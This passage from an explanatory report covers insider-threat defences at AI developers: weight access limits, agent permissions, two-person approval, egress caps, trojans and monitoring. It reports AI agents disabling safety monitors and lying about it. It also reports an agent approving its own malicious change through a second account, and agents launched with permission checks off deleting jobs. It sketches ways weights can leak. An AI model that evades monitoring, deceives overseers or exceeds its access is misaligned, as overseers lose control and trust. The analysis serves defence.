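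The assumption of independence is wrong, and the error can be large. Colleagues use the same software, fall for the same phishing campaign and attract the same intelligence service. In the extreme case, where a single flaw exposes everybody or nobody, the chance of at least one compromise is *q*, and cutting the list from 1,000 people to 50 does not lower it. Real companies fall in between. For a given *q*, shared weaknesses make the formula overstate the chance of at least one compromise and understate the chance of many at once.

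People's risks are also unequal. A foreign service that learns which 50 people can reach the weights will concentrate on them. If that raised each person's risk from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of at least one compromise would be 39%, which is still lower than 63% but much higher than 5%. But a company can afford to protect 50 people far better than 1,000. The formula also assumes that one person can do the damage alone, which would no longer hold if a second person's approval were required.

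RAND's interviewees disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts that number to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND did not settle the argument, but it suggested that much of the conflict between security and productivity would disappear if companies changed what people with access can do with the weights.

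### Using weights without being able to copy them

Most work with a model does not require the weights file itself, so RAND's SL3 rules forbid even authorised staff from reading the weights directly and offer three alternatives.

In the tightest arrangement, staff reach the weights only through functions that the security team has reviewed. Members of the public already use one such function when they send text to a chatbot and get text back. Researchers who train a model further need more, so RAND proposes two functions, one for each half of a training step. The first takes an input in numerical form, runs it through the model and returns the final layer's results. The second takes gradients for that layer, which are numbers showing how its results should change, and works backwards to return the gradients for the input. Researchers can do a good deal of training with these functions without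 receiving the weights.

Reviewing the functions takes skill, because one that looks harmless can leak all the model's weights. RAND gives the example of code that returns a single weight on request, which an engineer can call repeatedly until it has returned them all. Code that runs the model with any loss function the user chooses and reports the result is just as dangerous. A loss function is the formula that scores a model's errors during training, and the engineer could presumably write one whose "score" was really a piece of the weights.

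For research that requires more freedom, RAND suggests a secure server where approved staff can run any code, with a cap on how much data comes out. The third alternative places no limit on code or output, but the work happens on an isolated computer or network. The company disables external connections such as USB and Bluetooth, and guards ensure no electronic devices enter or leave the room. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work but expensive and hard to expand. It also relies on people being unable to carry much out in their heads or on paper, and RAND warns that hidden electronics may become harder to keep out.

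RAND would allow at most 100 people to access the capped server, 50 to access the isolated network, and 20 to copy the weights. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve every deliberate copy of the full weights, such as one made to set up a new data centre. No outside service would have access.

These rules would disrupt existing work. RAND acknowledged in 2024 that many common workflows fail all three tests because they give the user the complete weights. Its examples include popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Interpretability is a large part of AI safety research, so adopting the rules before rebuilding these tools could slow a company's safety work.

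The interfaces protect weights because weights are so large. A screen shows a few thousand characters, so photographing a one-terabyte model would take hundreds of millions of pictures. A single picture could capture a training method, so companies have to protect training methods mainly by limiting how many people have access to them.

### OpenAI's shared repository

A November 2026 Reuters article, carried by The Indian Express, described how far OpenAI had been from this ideal. Five people familiar with the company's practices said it stored most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo. Anyone who could open it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. Some staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders before ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

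Companies use monorepos partly because an engineer can follow a problem from one project into another and fix both together. At OpenAI, the repository's size and complexity may also have deterred some would-be attackers. AI agents have removed much of that obstacle because they can search large amounts of material quickly. The same permission to read the repository therefore gives its holder much more than it did a few years ago.

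OpenAI disputes the implication that its main secrets were left unprotected. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the critical details of its models, including their weights. The two accounts could both be true, because every engineer could have access to many projects but not the most valuable ones. How serious this is depends on which projects every engineer can see, and outsiders cannot check that. The reporting relies on anonymous sources, but OpenAI denied only part of what they said.

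The same people said OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, which hosts its code, and on Slack, its workplace chat system. OpenAI and one of those people said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work. In 2023 an outsider broke in and took details about GPT-4, according to three people. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. That is reassuring about its restricted channels, but it means the outsider needed no more access than any employee had.

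Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development at OpenAI, now runs an effort to secure the company's internal systems, and in August 2026 he moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a recent sprint, possibly part of the same effort, in which more than 250 people worked across over 100 service areas and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. On 2 November OpenAI announced plans for another sprint with Cathedral Systems. The security start-up had said days earlier that it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data accessed included some business contact information and basic account records.

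OpenAI describes the completed sprint as finding and fixing software flaws. This work protects the company against outsiders and against insiders who would exploit a flaw to gain extra access rights, but it does little about employees whose ordinary access is too broad.

Fixing that in a monorepo is awkward because GitHub cannot hide one folder from someone who can read the rest of the repository (Plumb 2026, *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*). It can, however, require colleagues to review a change before it takes effect, so a company can control quite precisely who alters which part of the code. A company can therefore protect a monorepo against sabotage much better than against copying. If it wants compartments, it has to split the code up and lose some of the convenience that made the monorepo attractive.

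### Agents that act with an employee's permissions

Saltzer and Schroeder's rule covered programs as well as people, and AI agents have made it urgent to apply the rule to programs. A coding agent needs permission to read and change code. The easiest way to provide it is to let the agent use the permissions of the employee who started it, but the agent can then reach everything that employee can, even though its task may involve only one small program.

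The security start-up Hacktron demonstrated the danger in July 2026. Its researchers combined a flaw in OpenAI's public community forum with a weakness in the company's login system to take over the accounts of people who had signed in to the forum, including OpenAI employees. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's code. Through that connection the researchers reached the company's monorepo less than 72 hours after finding the forum flaw. They proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading the source code. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the researchers reported the problem.

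The researchers did not have to attack the code store, because the agent already had a key to it. They also noted that people connect these tools to Slack and email, so the same account could in theory have exposed much more. The flaw put every employee who had signed in to the forum at risk, and the exposure formula does not account for this kind of shared weakness.

Internal search tools create a related problem without any break-in. An assistant that answers questions from a company's documents usually draws on everything the person asking is allowed to read, including things they would never have found alone. Prosecutors say Alfozan used such a tool to learn about meetings with Saudi officials. Companies have long tolerated over-broad permissions partly because few people go looking through old folders, but an assistant searches those folders every time someone asks a question.

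Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for Pennsylvania whom Plumb interviewed, advises companies to examine the credential first and the agent afterwards. A security team should find out which account or key each agent uses, and what that account can read, change or connect to. Avakian would give each agent its own identity, credentials that expire quickly and the narrowest permissions possible. An agent that only needs to read code should not be able to change it. Most of this is ordinary least privilege, and the tools exist. GitHub, for example, can issue access tokens that expire after an hour. But an agent can search a codebase much faster than a person and could do a lot in that hour, so short-lived credentials also need narrow permissions.

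In the survey behind Gekker and colleagues' agenda, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance among AI security priorities. The paper discloses that one of its contributors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, but the ranking came from the people surveyed.

Agents can also misuse permissions without an attacker. In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents weakened safety monitoring during internal coding work. One turned off alerts intended for the security team. The other removed a monitor from a program and then told the programmer that it had not, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The company had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The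 Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents in the first two cases considered whether to keep the safeguards, then treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said it did not yet know whether the models were overzealous or had a tendency to evade monitoring.

For access control, the agents' ability to do this matters more than the explanation. An agent repairing a testing system needs to edit that system, but it doesn't need to be able to silence the security team's alerts. The Frontier Model Forum's brief calls the relevant principle separation of duties, which means dividing tasks so that no one person or team can carry out an operation with broad effects. Here, that would mean the coding accounts could not alter the monitoring. OpenAI says it is making monitoring harder for models to disable.

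Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) that such models should count as insiders. They focus on US government agencies, whose insider-risk policies mostly refer to "a person" or to personnel and so may not cover AI models. In their view, a model with authorised access that acts against its operator's wishes poses a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of a human employee. They acknowledge that the worst behaviour has appeared mostly in artificial tests and may not occur in ordinary use.

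The comparison between AI agents and human insiders holds well for access, since a narrow permission limits a person and a program in the same way. It is weaker for vetting, prosecution and help for someone under threat, which all assume a human insider. Responsibility can also be hard to assign when an agent uses an employee's own account. The access log may record the agent's actions under the employee's name, and an investigator could mistake a malfunction for theft, or believe a thief who blames the agent. Giving agents separate identities would remove much of that confusion.

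### What restriction costs

Each of these measures delays people or keeps useful information from them. An engineer who cannot see another team's code may repeat its work or miss the cause of a fault. Limits on access also hinder agents, which are most useful when they can see how the parts of a system fit together. Companies also rely on openness to attract staff and help people come up with ideas.

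Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, argues that companies will not accept these costs. He wrote on X that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves against America's greatest adversaries. His claim makes economic sense. A company that slows down loses ground to its rivals immediately, while a theft may never happen or may go unnoticed. Part of the harm from a theft on behalf of a foreign state would also fall on the public, which gives the company less reason to spend money preventing it.

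OpenAI's decision to move a quarter of its production engineers to security, when they could have been building products, counts against the strongest version of DePue's claim. But the move came in August, after Hacktron's break-in and after OpenAI's own agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, which drew scrutiny from the White House. The move shows that a company will give up product work after a scare, whereas DePue's argument is about what companies do in ordinary times. Moving engineers to security also slows research less than tents and short lists do, because the researchers can go on working as before.

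His argument is much stronger for some measures than for others. Expiring permissions and removing unused rights take little effort, so competition is a poor excuse for not doing them. Splitting a monorepo is a large one-time project. Strict compartments and keeping the number of people with access to the weights in the low tens slow work every day. RAND's experts disagreed most about these measures, giving very different estimates of how costly and how necessary they would be, and RAND did not measure the lost productivity. Without that measurement, managers who see delays every week will tend to give them more weight than a theft that has not happened.

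Theft can also shrink a company's lead, which consists largely of methods its rivals lack. If a rival obtains those methods, the company loses the time it spent developing them. DePue's reasoning therefore applies less well to secrets that would help a direct competitor than to dangers that mainly affect other people.

### The cryptography findings

In 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and reported them to the US government. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models (Anthropic, 2026). They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different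 mathematics, and the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public.

The Trump administration wanted more than restricted access and asked the companies to pause this line of work, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to confirm that they were still running encryption tests.

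The findings are easier to compartmentalise than most AI research. They are recent, so few people are likely to have seen them, and engineers working on other products do not need them. Limiting access to a small group would therefore do little to slow the companies down. But even without seeing the documents, someone with access to the model that produced the findings could ask it to look for them again. This is presumably why both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

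Access lists cannot prevent someone else from making the same discovery. The weaknesses are mathematical facts, and two companies found weaknesses of this kind separately, so a third laboratory with a strong enough model might well do the same. Restricting access mainly gives others time to change their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Many other organisations will probably take longer, and the findings will remain worth stealing until those organisations have finished.

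## Requiring two people, and limiting how much data can leave

Even a short access list includes people who could do serious harm alone. A company can remove that power by requiring a second person to approve the most sensitive actions. The Frontier Model Forum brief calls this quorum-based access and recommends it for security-critical tasks, to protect against negligent errors as well as malice.

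### From request to record

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) outlines the company's two-person approval process for access to its model weights. An employee who needs the weights must request access, prove their identity with a physical security key, and give a written reason. Requiring the key means a stolen password is not enough. A reviewer can check the reason against what the team is working on, and investigators can later compare a thief's stated reason with what the thief did.

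A second person then approves or refuses the request. Anthropic does not say who qualifies. The reviewer should understand the work well enough to notice an odd request and should have nothing to fear from refusing it, which rules out the requester's subordinates. Letting software pick the reviewer is also safer, since a dishonest employee would otherwise choose a colleague who approves requests without questioning them.

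Approved access ends automatically after a limited period. Anthropic has not published the length of that period, but according to its February 2026 risk report, its most powerful cloud accounts require a new sign-in every hour. The system should also record who asked, why, who agreed and what the employee did next, and neither person should be able to edit the record. Because nobody has permanent access under such a system, any contact with the weights that does not match an approved request is suspicious. Anthropic counts this as a benefit because its security team has less to watch.

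The reviewer approves access but does not see everything the employee does with it. Two-person approval makes theft by an ordinary engineer harder, but Anthropic does not claim that its ASL-3 standard as a whole would prevent it. The standard excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it covers, and Anthropic defines them as anyone who has permanent access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. That includes an ordinary engineer who is allowed to file a request.

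### How much a second person helps

The exposure formula in the last section gave the chance that at least one person on a list becomes a danger in a year. If a theft takes two people, the relevant figure is the chance that at least two of them do. With *n* people who each have an independent chance *q*, that is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n* − *nq*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1)

The two subtracted terms are the chance that nobody becomes a danger and the chance that exactly one person does. For 50 people at the same invented value of 0.1%, the chance that at least two become a danger is about 0.12%, compared with about 5% when one person is enough.

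| People with access | Chance of at least one dangerous person in a year | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.12% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

With two-person approval, a small risk is roughly proportional to the number of possible pairs. Fifty people make 1,225 pairs and 25 people make 300, so halving the list of people with access cuts the risk to about a quarter. Without a second approver, it would cut the risk only by half. Two-person approval is therefore a poor substitute for a short list. By this calculation, 1,000 people who need a second person's approval pose a greater risk than 50 people who can act alone.

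The 0.12% estimate is almost certainly too low, because the risks are not independent. Colluders usually know and recruit each other, and the three defendants in the phone-chip case are relatives. An intelligence service that knows about the rule can also deliberately target two people, and may threaten both. If a shared software flaw had a 0.5% chance each year of exposing several accounts at once, that risk alone would be about four times the calculated one.

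Reviewers approving requests out of habit is probably a bigger problem than collusion. If an honest reviewer approves a bad request with probability *h*, one dangerous person is enough in a fraction *h* of cases, which adds about 4.8% × *h* to the yearly risk for the group of 50. At *h* = 2.5%, or one bad request in 40, careless approval adds as much risk as collusion. If reviewers approve half of all bad requests, the total yearly risk is about 2.5%, so the rule only halves the original risk.

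Nobody seems to have published a value of *h* for access to weights, but there is some evidence from a similar task. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, usually asks the user to approve any command they have not already allowed. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that this review appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. It thought this was probably because nearly all such reviews turn up nothing malicious, so users stop being careful. Most users also approved code changes automatically. Requests for weights should be rarer and more serious than requests from a coding agent, so reviewers may take more care over them. A company could measure *h* by having its security team file some bad requests, and could lower it by giving each reviewer fewer requests.

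AI reviewers do not get bored, and Anthropic already uses Claude to help check routine code changes. One automated check compares a change's stated purpose with its actual effect, which a tired colleague might not do. But Claude also writes a good deal of the code, and an author and reviewer based on the same model may miss the same things. Anthropic has people review code before it enters the shared codebase, which limits the problem as long as they actually read it.

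The two approvals must also come from two different people. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested several models with their usual safeguards removed and internet access switched on. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used a second account, which it also controlled, to approve its own change, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of that document. This would be harder inside an AI developer, because the company issues accounts, while anyone can register one on such a project. But a developer that gives agents their own identities, as security advisers recommend, must ensure that an employee and that employee's agent never count as two people.

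### How Google enforces code review

A company that guards its weights file also has to guard the programs that can read it, because an engineer who is not allowed to open the file might otherwise write a program that opens it. Google's system for preventing this is Binary Authorization for Borg, named after the software that runs Google's programs across its data centres. Google published an account of it in December 2019 (Google, 2019) and last updated the technical description in May 2024.

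Under this system, at least one engineer other than the author has to approve a change to the code, and so do the owners of the affected system. An isolated build system then turns the approved code into a program and issues a signed certificate that lists what went into it and records a digital fingerprint of the result. When somebody tries to launch the program, Borg checks the certificate against the rules for that service. If the check fails, Borg does not start the program or give it the credentials it needs to reach data, even if the person trying to launch it is authorised to do so.

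Ordinary code review does not ensure that the approved code is the code that runs, so an engineer could have a harmless version approved and then run a different one. Google prevents this by tying the approval to the exact program that runs. By default, the settings for launching a program go through the same review, so an engineer cannot change what an approved program does by altering its settings.

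Administrators who can change the rule are a weakness in any such system. Google treats the rules for each service as code, so changing them also requires a review. It allows an override in emergencies, because a team repairing an outage may not have time to wait for a reviewer. Anyone who uses the override has to give a reason. Google's system then logs the launch with a snapshot of the code and alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service. At least once a day, another process looks for running programs that do not meet the current rules, including any launched through the override.

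An override that leaves no record is more dangerous, as Anthropic discovered. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological-weapons material blocked nothing in the traffic of the outside contractors who rate its models' answers. According to rud.is, this affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer for eleven months. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The setting was unrelated to weight access, but any control can fail this way if one switch turns off both the control and its record.

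Agents can also use a bypass that people have forgotten. rud.is describes another incident, in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Following old instructions, the agent started others with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because nothing was monitoring the agents. It has since added controls that it thinks would very probably have prevented the bypass. Anthropic had already said in 2025 that it still needed to reduce the exceptions to its controls and the ways to bypass them.

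Google designed its system mainly to protect user data, and the system would not have stopped Linwei Ding, who copied documents he was allowed to read. A developer could put its weights behind the same check, so that no unreviewed program could load them. Google says the system has reduced insider risk but gives no figures. Services that handle no sensitive data can have looser rules, a few others can opt out with a justification, and Google often cannot apply the same review to changes that outsiders make to open-source code.

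For an AI developer, the most important exception is machine-learning code. Google says that human review before each launch does not suit this code because it is developed iteratively. It says it uses other controls instead, but does not describe them. Researchers may try dozens of small variations in a day, and a colleague who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. Anthropic has a similar gap, since it reviews most of the important code used directly in model development but only some of its research code.

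### Sabotage

Review matters more for sabotage than for theft because damage to a model is hard to find afterwards. A US research programme spent several years looking for ways to detect and remove hidden triggers in AI models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main detection methods. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, and works much less well on large models. The other works backwards to find the trigger. It was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, but it takes a lot of computing power and is infeasible for large language models because the range of possible triggers is too large. Nobody knows how to remove a trigger completely without harming the model's normal performance.

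A reviewer who notices a suspicious change to training code can block it before it takes effect. Training data is harder to protect this way. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses, so someone who can add data may face much less scrutiny than someone who changes code.

The best-known accusation of sabotage comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In October 2024 it said that an intern on its commercial technology team had maliciously interfered with model training for a research project, and that it had dismissed the intern in August. Online posts had claimed that the interference affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. In November Reuters,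 citing a state-owned Chinese newspaper, reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), accusing him of manipulating code and making unauthorised changes.

Almost everything known about the case comes from ByteDance, which had reason to play down the damage to its business. But even by its own account, an intern disrupted other people's work. The intern targeted a research project, the kind of work that mandatory review covers least well. Instead of reviewing every experiment, a company can keep each researcher's experiments separate and require approval only for changes to the code and machines that teams share.

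Insiders can also change a model's behaviour without touching its weights, by editing its system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. This happened twice in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. In February, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, and that xAI had reversed it.

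On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a particular answer on a political subject. The change broke company policy and bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes. xAI did not name the person who made it.

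So by May at the latest, xAI had a rule requiring review, but someone could still change the prompt without review. Google's check at launch is designed for this situation, since it blocks unreviewed changes whatever the intent of the person making them. xAI announced additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

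Of these measures, only the additional checks would prevent an unauthorised change. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders notice a bad instruction, if the published text is what Grok uses. The monitoring team could shorten an incident, but it would have to act quickly because a chatbot can reply to thousands of people in an hour.

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. xAI said that a change to code feeding into the bot, active for 16 hours, had made Grok prone to echo extremist posts by X users. xAI did not describe the change as unauthorised. A second person can confirm that a colleague is allowed to make a change and has described it honestly, but may be no better than the colleague at predicting how the model will respond. Preventing such incidents depends more on testing changes before release than on who approves them.

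Anthropic is developing a check for another kind of tampering, in which someone swaps or alters the model that answers requests. In October 2026 it reported a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began digitally signing all model output that passes between its internal systems. This has caught one rare, harmless error so far, which at least suggests that the signatures can reveal small discrepancies.

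### Egress limits

Someone who gets past the approval rules still has to move the weights out of the building or across the network. An egress limit caps the amount of data that can leave a protected system in a given time. For example, if a company stores 1,000 GB of model weights on a network that lets out 5 GB a day, a thief who used the whole allowance every day would need 200 days to copy them.

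The delay gives the company time to detect and stop a theft, so it can set the limit by dividing the size of the file by the time it expects to need. Using the 81-day average that CISA cites for containing an insider incident, the cap would be about 12 GB a day. At 5 GB a day, about 400 GB would have gone by the 81st day, and a thief generally cannot run a model with only two-fifths of its weights. The company should base this calculation on the smallest usable version of the model, since engineers routinely compress models so that they need less computing power to run. At 5 GB a day, a version a quarter of the size would be out in 50 days.

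The same cap does almost nothing to protect documents. Two thousand pages of plain text, roughly the amount the jury saw in Ding's case, come to about 6 MB, which would take under two minutes to send at a steady 5 GB a day. A limit low enough to delay them would also stop staff from sending ordinary email, and it would still miss photographed screens and recorded meetings. Egress limits therefore protect model weights much better than they protect the ideas behind them.

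In May 2025, Anthropic described its limits on outbound data as preliminary, and as more specific to protecting weights than its other controls, most of which follow established practice elsewhere. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company hoped eventually to make the limits so low that a thief could hardly take the weights without being noticed, even after breaking into much of the rest of its network. To set the limits, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its ability to detect other problems.

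A company that serves the public cannot set one low limit on all outgoing data. A token of text takes up about four bytes, so a service that produces 250 billion tokens a day sends out roughly 1 TB of answers. The company has to distinguish this traffic from other data, which somebody might try to disguise as answers. Checking that answers come from the model, as Anthropic's prototype does, would make that harder. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) is based on the same idea.

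Companies also have to move weights legitimately, for instance to a new data centre, and every such transfer needs an exception to the limit. If one administrator can raise the limit alone, that person can defeat it, so raising it should require a second person. Egress limits cover only the network, and 1 TB fits on a pocket-sized disk. In October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its goals, explaining that this matters more as it builds its own.

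Outsiders cannot easily judge how well these controls work in practice. rud.is reports that egress limits and two-person approval were still among the ten controls for weights listed in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version blacks out caveats on six of the ten and does not identify which six. Anthropic has good reason to hide weaknesses from thieves, but readers cannot tell whether the egress limit is 5 GB a day or 500 GB.

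The strictest egress limit is zero, which means keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection. Anthropic regards its present limits as a step towards possibly doing this. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments, mostly to find out how much productivity its staff would lose, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the physical security that such environments would need. Anthropic has not published the productivity results, which would help to settle the disagreement among RAND's experts about how burdensome strict limits are.

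## Monitoring access and spotting misuse

Approval rules and egress limits do little about an employee who takes small files they have permission to read. Google had given Linwei Ding access to what he copied, so it could stop him only by noticing what he did with it. The Frontier Model Forum brief therefore also recommends that AI developers keep accurate records of who has access to what, log people's actions and use tools that detect unusual behaviour.

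The *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), from the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF), is a US government manual for its own departments. It begins with choosing a senior official to be responsible for the whole programme, then covers staffing, training, access to information, network monitoring, and analysis and response. Google's handling of Ding suggests that analysis and response are the hard part, because the network records already contained the evidence.

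### From a log entry to the police

Suppose an engineer's account opens 300 of another team's design documents between midnight and 2 a.m. The access log records the account, the files, the times and the computer. It can't show who was at the keyboard or why they wanted the documents, and most of the later steps are attempts to find out.

Device and badge records help establish who accessed the documents. If the documents went to the engineer's usual laptop, and the engineer's badge had opened the office door an hour earlier, a stolen password is unlikely. An unfamiliar computer in another city would make one much more likely. Neither kind of record proves who it was. A badge record shows only where the badge was, and a colleague scanned Ding's badge for him while he was in China.

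The engineer may also have left an AI agent running overnight. A bulletin from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at US defence contractors, found that 44% of the organisations surveyed could see little or nothing of what their AI agents did. The figure comes from FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Illumio.

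Software then compares the activity with a baseline, a model of what is normal for this person and for colleagues in similar jobs. Three hundred documents would be unusual for a recruiter but not for an engineer who joined the other team on Monday. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI in cybersecurity, explains that baselines take a lot of work because people's habits keep changing, so analysts who know the organisation have to keep adjusting the model. To tell misuse from an odd but legitimate task, they also need to know the person's role, current work and the data involved. If someone has copied a few files every week since joining, the software will treat that as normal, even if it is misuse.

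When activity departs far enough from the baseline, the software raises an alert. A company can also plant decoys, files that look valuable but that nobody needs for work, and watch who opens them. This doesn't require a definition of normal behaviour, but honest people will open a few decoys by accident or out of curiosity. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models how much evidence of this kind a company should require before it accuses someone. Requiring more evidence reduces false accusations if nothing else changes, but that advantage can disappear once the company adjusts the number of decoys and the length of monitoring to catch the same share of thieves. The best threshold depends on how harmful it is to leave a thief in place compared with accusing an innocent person, and a company would have to estimate both harms itself.

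Monitoring computers doesn't catch every sign of misuse. OpenAI's staff found the recorder behind the conference-room television during a routine sweep for bugs. According to ynet's Hebrew-language report *סערה ב-OpenAI*, the room had no security camera at the time. Cameras elsewhere had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan near the room about twelve times in the previous month, but footage of an employee near a meeting room is weak evidence of misuse until someone knows that a device is hidden inside.

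After an alert, an analyst does triage, which means looking for an innocent explanation such as a new project, a night shift or a request from the other team. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors people's sessions with AI agents and sends suspicious ones to analysts. The analysts judged 34% of the alerts to be real problems and 49% to be false alarms, often caused by long sessions on large codebases. The other 17% were real but harmless, mostly the work of staff who attack the company's systems to test them. The most frequent real problem was an exposed password or key, which is a common mistake. Thieves are much rarer, so if a detector is looking for them, the share of its alerts that are real will probably be well below 34%.

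Analysts who see the same false alarm every day tend to tell the software to ignore it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of collections of detection rules, finds that these exceptions accumulate and persist. Each may be sensible, but a thief whose activity matches one will not set off an alarm.

If the analyst can't explain an alert, the company should review everything else the account has done, which Google did in Ding's case only after a tip. It also has to decide whether to cut off the person's access, which stops further loss but warns the suspect, who may destroy evidence. After finding the recorder, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and ynet reports that it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. Waiting was reasonable there because executives could stop using the room, but it would be much riskier with model weights, which the company cannot get back once they are stolen.

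Companies can also spoil evidence. In Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*, cybersecurity adviser Adam Pilton says OpenAI could have destroyed fingerprints or DNA by mishandling the recorder.

The last step is to refer the case to the police. OpenAI took its findings to the FBI, whose agents arrested Alfozan nine days after the discovery. With a warrant, police can search a home, a phone and a personal computer, which an employer generally cannot. Investigators found the 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's own devices. But the company gives up control over the timing and may have to discuss its secrets in court. Contractors that hold US government secrets have less choice, because DCSA (2026) requires them to gather, combine and report signs of an insider threat.

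### Who should see what

By this stage of an investigation, a company may have read a person's messages and traced their movements around the building, and most of the people it investigates will have done nothing wrong. It can reduce the intrusion by showing each person working on the case only the information they need.

The analyst who handles the first alert needs to know that an engineer on a certain team opened 300 files, but usually doesn't need the engineer's name, which software can replace with a code. If the alert still looks suspicious, a lawyer or someone else outside the security team can approve revealing the name and reading the relevant messages. Human resources staff don't need to see the files to confirm that the engineer has changed teams or resigned. The engineer's manager can confirm an assignment but should learn as little as possible about the case, since the manager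 may be involved, warn the engineer, or keep suspecting an innocent engineer for years.

On 28 January 2026 CISA published guidance on building insider threat teams that combine physical security, cybersecurity and staff awareness, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks* reports that CISA expects varied perspectives to help the team recognise patterns faster. A team drawn from several departments is less likely to mistake a family crisis for espionage. However, more people will know who is under suspicion, which is a reason to limit what each member can see.

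AI developers also need to monitor their investigators, because they can read almost anyone's messages and know which actions set off alarms. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent who spied for Moscow for about two decades until his arrest in 2001, searched the bureau's case files for his own name to check whether anyone suspected him. Abuse can also be more ordinary, as when an investigator looks up a former partner or an executive tries to find out which employees have been criticising him.

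A company can guard against this by recording every search an investigator makes, requiring a case number for each one, and having someone outside the security team review the record. Suppressing an alert should require two people. Alerts about the head of security or a senior executive need a separate route, perhaps to the board, because otherwise they will go to the suspect or the suspect's subordinates.

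### Why most alerts are false

Mika Aalto, who runs the security company Hoxhunt, told SecureWorld that insider threats are "needles in boxes of needles", because everyone a company monitors is an authorised user doing a job. The rarity of insider threats is also a problem, even for a very good detector.

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, 5 of whom are harmful insiders, and its detector catches 90% of harmful insiders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average, it flags 4.5 of the 5 insiders and about 50 of the other 4,995 staff. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are harmful insiders, is therefore 4.5 out of roughly 54, or about 8%.

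With a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the formula is

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

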